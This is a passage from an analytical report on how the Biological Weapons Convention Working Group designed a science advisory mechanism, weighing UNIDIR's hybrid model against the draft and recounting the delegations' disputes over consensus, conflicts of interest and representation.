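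The organisers concluded that the hybrid was feasible and beneficial, and that it was more than a political compromise because each stage had added something. The evidence that each stage added something is weak. The open meeting was supposed to narrow the topic, but the questions discussed in Trieste were still very broad, and according to the meeting's record, the breakout groups raised many of the same issues as the online meeting. The organisers were also assessing their own exercise and had no single-stage meeting to compare it with.

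The trial shows that scientists from 32 countries can discuss a sensitive subject and accept a common report within two days. But it left out the steps most likely to cause trouble. The organisers picked the topic and the experts, so governments did not have to agree on either. Participants made no recommendations, which would be much of the work of UNIDIR's committee. No one had to worry that a sentence in the report might be used against their country at the next Review Conference. The committee would also have only about half as many people as the trial.

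## How far did UNIDIR's work shape the Working Group's draft?

The Working Group's draft would create an open meeting of experts and a small committee, as in UNIDIR's hybrid model. UNIDIR helped keep negotiators aware of that idea. But governments and other organisations promoted similar designs, and the draft lacks most of the features that distinguish UNIDIR's version.

### Two mechanisms in one package

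The Ninth Review Conference decided at the end of 2022 to develop a science mechanism and a mechanism for cooperation under Article X, but it established neither. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, recalled in August 2026 that States had come close to creating both but "were not ready to do so", according to the United Nations transcript.

The Conference left the details to the Working Group, which is open to every State Party. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces its mandate, which covers seven topics: science, Article X, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for countries threatened by a biological attack, and the Convention's institutions and finances. The group works by consensus. The Conference gave it 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish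 before the end of 2025, but it did not. Its recommendations take effect only if the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, or an earlier special conference adopts them.

The pairing partly satisfies the few respondents to UNIDIR's survey who had wanted verification or an Article X institution first. Supporters of Article X now had a mechanism of their own to negotiate, while supporters of verification got only a place on the agenda and, later, broad agreement that the 2027 conference should set up another working group to discuss it. Even that was a change in the long dispute over verification, in which CBW Events (2022) described a 2021 proposal for a working group, made by US Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins, as a significant development.

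In 2021, Revill and colleagues judged that a science mechanism could win consensus only as part of a wider package. They were right, but that is not evidence that their study influenced the draft. Non-Aligned countries had asked for an Article X committee before the study came out, and negotiators hardly needed it to know that these countries would want something in return for accepting a science mechanism.

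The two mechanisms have stayed together since. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates reordered paragraphs in August 2026 so that the two texts would match.

### What UNIDIR and others contributed

UNIDIR's work on the Convention went beyond the 2021 study. UNODA put UNIDIR's *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference* on the reading list for a course on the treaty, along with UNIDIR papers on stakeholders' views and on compliance. UN staff evidently used this work for teaching, but the reading list does not establish whether negotiators used it.

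The webinar of 25 April 2024 gave UNIDIR access to the Friends of the Chair, the diplomats who led work on particular topics for the Working Group's chair. The Friends of the Chair later produced the material behind the first combined draft, which the group received in August 2025. UNIDIR and UNODA organised the webinar with them. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), it was meant to support the group's work and stimulate thinking about the mechanism between sessions. The chair at the time, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Damico, was due to open it.

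Later in 2024, most delegates who expressed a preference were content with a hybrid, and fewer than in 2023 held out for a purely limited or a purely open body. According to CBW Events (2024), this was because a hybrid contained the elements that most of them wanted, even if it also contained some they were less keen on. Revill and colleagues had made much the same argument. But delegates could have reached it by listening to each other for a year, and the InterAcademy Partnership had tried out a hybrid in Trieste two months before the webinar.

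On 20 August 2026, during the Working Group's ninth session, UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held a public discussion of what other advisory bodies had learned. UNODA (2026) lists speakers from the OPCW board, the United Nations University and the International Science Council. UNIDIR (2026) reported two main lessons: recording dissent openly in a final report can be more useful than forcing agreement, and scientific advice has an effect only once someone has translated it for diplomats, for example in short briefs and informal meetings.

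The October 2025 draft already reflected the first lesson, ten months before the discussion, by providing for minority views in every substantive report. It reflected the second less fully. It listed annual reviews, annual reports, a broad study for each Review Conference and reports from temporary working groups, but no short briefing papers, which were among the most popular products in UNIDIR's survey.

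Other organisations also argued for a review mechanism. The InterAcademy Partnership, whose 2016 roundtable predated UNIDIR's study, presented its Trieste trial to delegates in Geneva and acknowledged that the concept needed refinement before and even during implementation. In 2025 the International Science Council called for a dedicated mechanism to give all States Parties timely advice, whatever their scientific resources. It objected that the Convention had relied on ad hoc panels and occasional submissions from national delegations.

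A 45-minute briefing at the August 2026 session is a good example of an ad hoc panel. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described what current AI systems can do in biology. Delegates who were free at 9 a.m. could attend, but nobody was assigned to assess the briefing or report on it to the others.

### The draft beside UNIDIR's hybrid

In the Working Group's draft, the small committee is called the Reporting Committee and the open meeting is called the Review Group. The comparison below uses the October 2025 text, updated with changes that delegates had accepted or largely accepted by the end of August 2026.

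| Feature | UNIDIR's hybrid (2021) | Working Group's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Open stage | One week, for government nominees and selected outside experts | Review Group, with one expert per State Party, for four days |
| Small committee | 20 experts | Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts |
| Who appoints the committee | Chair of the Meeting of States Parties | Review Conference |
| Report on the open stage | Written by a rapporteur from the support unit | Adopted by the Review Group itself |
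| Leadership | The committee has its own chair and two vice-chairs | One chair and two vice-chairs lead both bodies |
| Where results go | A dedicated session of the Meeting of States Parties | States Parties every year through the Review Group, with a five-year compilation for the Review Conference |
| Temporary working groups | None specified | Up to 15 members each |
| Funding | Assessed for basic costs, voluntary for extra questions | Assessed for the committee's experts, mixed for temporary working groups |
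| New staff | One post | Three posts in October 2025, number since left open |

The overall sequence is the same, and both designs rely on assessed contributions for the core work and allow voluntary money for extras.

UNIDIR's proposals and the draft differ most in how much they leave to individual officials. UNIDIR would let the chair of the annual meeting pick the committee and a staff member write the first report. The draft gives both tasks to larger bodies that work by consensus. Governments can accept this arrangement more easily, but a single government can also obstruct it more easily. If a Review Conference could not agree on a list of 25 names, the committee might not exist for the next five years. Delegates raised this problem in February 2026 but did not settle it, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

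In other respects, the committee looks more like UNIDIR's limited-participation model, or the OPCW board that model drew on. It has up to 25 members who serve as individuals, and meets twice a year. The October 2025 text also set a general term of three years, renewable once.

The mechanism in the draft would also cost more than UNIDIR's hybrid. At UNIDIR's 2021 prices, the draft's two three-day committee meetings and three new staff would cost about $712,000 a year, excluding meeting rooms, translation and interpretation. UNIDIR's whole hybrid came to about $400,000. Most of the difference comes from staff, so the total depends heavily on how many posts States Parties approve.

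### What was still in dispute

On the first day of the August 2026 session, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, tried to save time by setting aside two subjects on which delegations were far apart: consensus and the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties. Both still came up repeatedly.

Some delegations wanted each part of the mechanism to adopt its reports by consensus. Many of them accepted that a report could set out the experts' differing views, which would stop one expert from suppressing a finding. Another dispute is whether the text should say that the Review Conference chooses the mechanism's broad themes "by consensus". Critics of this wording replied that the Working Group should not dictate how a Review Conference operates. Russia considers consensus important throughout the package, and supporters of its view argue that multilateral work depends on it. Others fear that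 it gives every State a veto over routine business.

This argument peaked on 18 August in a dispute over a single phrase. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript, records that delegates approved a paragraph sending the committee's annual reports to the Review Conference. Several then said they had misunderstood what they were approving. The United Kingdom objected that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine their value. The United States proposed sending them to the Meeting of States Parties, with support from France, Germany and South Korea.

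Russia answered that Article XII assigns the review of science to the Review Conference and that the article had not been amended. Iran wanted the committee to report to the Review Group, which would then advise the Review Conference. Cuba also opposed a role for the annual meeting.

The next day delegates reached a compromise in which the Review Group would report to "States Parties" every year and the Review Conference would receive a compilation. This wording gets the science to governments on time without naming the meeting that would discuss it. It does not settle who can make decisions between Review Conferences. The United Nations transcript shows that when delegates agreed on how to replace committee members who leave early, Russia accepted the text except for the words giving a role to the Meeting of States Parties. In the agreed version, States Parties meet "informally" instead.

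**Conflicts of interest.** The draft would require members of the committee and of temporary working groups to declare anything that might affect their impartiality. Canada said such declarations were routine in science. The United States supported them so that governments would know an adviser's background, but stressed that a declared interest need not disqualify anyone.

Russia saw no need for the paragraph. It argued that the government nominating an expert should check for conflicts of interest, and that rivals could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. Cuba thought other paragraphs already covered independence. Meyer repeatedly asked whether the expert or the country should be punished if an expert lied.

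Several delegations sought a compromise. India suggested voluntary declarations, but Panama thought these could undermine the mechanism. The United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the relevant body review the membership of anyone who gave false information. Poland pointed out that the OPCW board has a similar rule and said it had not seen any State abuse that rule. Poland's account is the best evidence anyone offered on Russia's worry, though it comes from one delegation's experience.

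Nearly every delegation that spoke wanted the text on selecting experts to mention fair geographical representation. Iran and China were among those that supported this, and Niger proposed wording that would make it an outcome and not just an aim. Most delegations also wanted "gender balance", while Russia and Iran preferred "equal opportunities" for men and women. The United States wanted none of this language and was the only delegation that declined to join a consensus. On the last day, Uganda said that a country with frequent outbreaks could hardly accept being left out of discussions that affected it.

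Most delegations supported the package as a whole. CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in recent sessions, but the dispute over geography and gender shows that the United States could also prevent agreement. Some obstacles were unrelated to science. On 18 August Russia withheld its approval from several paragraphs on the mechanism because another delegation would not confirm informally agreed wording elsewhere in the report. Arguments about trade restrictions and who may donate to the Article X fund could hold up the science mechanism in the same way.

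### What 93.5 per cent means

The Working Group marks text green when delegates have agreed to it in a formal meeting and yellow when they have agreed to it only in informal consultations. According to CBW Events (2025), about half of the draft was green in December 2025. Green and yellow text together made up about 75 per cent of the draft by the end of the February 2026 session and 93.5 per cent by the end of the August session.

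These figures cover the whole report, not just the part on science. They also measure the amount of text, not its difficulty, so a two-word dispute about consensus barely affects them. Yellow text is less secure than green text. When Meyer tried to turn it green in August, a delegation objected to the first paragraph, and he asked why governments sent people to informal consultations if they did not stand by the results.

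Green text can also lapse. Delegates agree to it *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If they do not, no State is bound by what it accepted earlier. Bencini warned in August that failure could return the Convention to where it was in 2021, before the Conference he had chaired, because States would not repeat the effort.

The tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the Convention still had no permanent body to assess new science, and warned that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Meyer had made a similar argument in August, citing reports that researchers had used AI to design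 viruses not previously seen in nature. He feared a gap between what the technology could do and what governments understood about it.

Even a successful session would not create the mechanism, since only a Review Conference or special conference can do that. Under one proposal, the mechanism's chair would compile the list of committee members before the Review Conference meets, but there would be no chair yet because the mechanism would not exist. Meyer told delegates that they might need special arrangements to let the 2027 conference put the decisions into effect at once. Otherwise, some decisions might have to wait for the next conference, in 2032.

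### How strong is the evidence of influence?

UNIDIR's involvement is well documented. It holds events with the Implementation Support Unit, and the two jointly publish the series *Technical briefs on emerging technologies and the BWC*. UNIDIR describes the Working Group's proposal as a "hybrid model", the same term it used in 2021.

This shows only that UNIDIR had the opportunity to shape the draft. The October 2025 text on the mechanism does not mention UNIDIR, but it does not credit any government's proposal either. It refers only to "experience from other advisory bodies", so the omission is weak evidence that UNIDIR had no influence.

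Some of the debates point to models other than UNIDIR's. Delegates defending the rule on conflicts of interest cited the OPCW board. In August 2025, when the Working Group was deciding how to choose the small committee, the chair pointed to the General Committee that each Review Conference appoints, which is about the same size (CBW Events, 2025). The Article X mechanism also has a wide body and a small one, although its small body would consist of governments rather than independent scientists. Delegates who wanted the two mechanisms to match had a reason to choose this structure whether or not they had read UNIDIR's study.

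The features that the draft shares with UNIDIR's hybrid are therefore the ones that could have come from the most sources. The case for direct influence would be much stronger if the draft had included a rapporteur from the support unit or a committee chosen by the chair of the annual meeting. UNIDIR more likely helped by setting out the hybrid clearly while governments were still arguing for one kind of membership or the other. The InterAcademy Partnership's trial may then have made the idea more familiar.

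Any influence that depended on briefing diplomats had weakened by 2026. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, recalled that various people and organisations had worked hard before the Ninth Review Conference to explain science advice to diplomats and officials. He does not name UNIDIR, but its project had included workshops in that period. By February 2026, he wrote, perhaps only a handful of the delegates had had that experience, and the lack of it was "palpable" in some of what they said. For instance, they debated whether the mechanism should produce "factual" or "substantive" reports but did not clearly explain the difference. Damico, the chair who was to open the webinar in April 2024, had moved to another post by that August.
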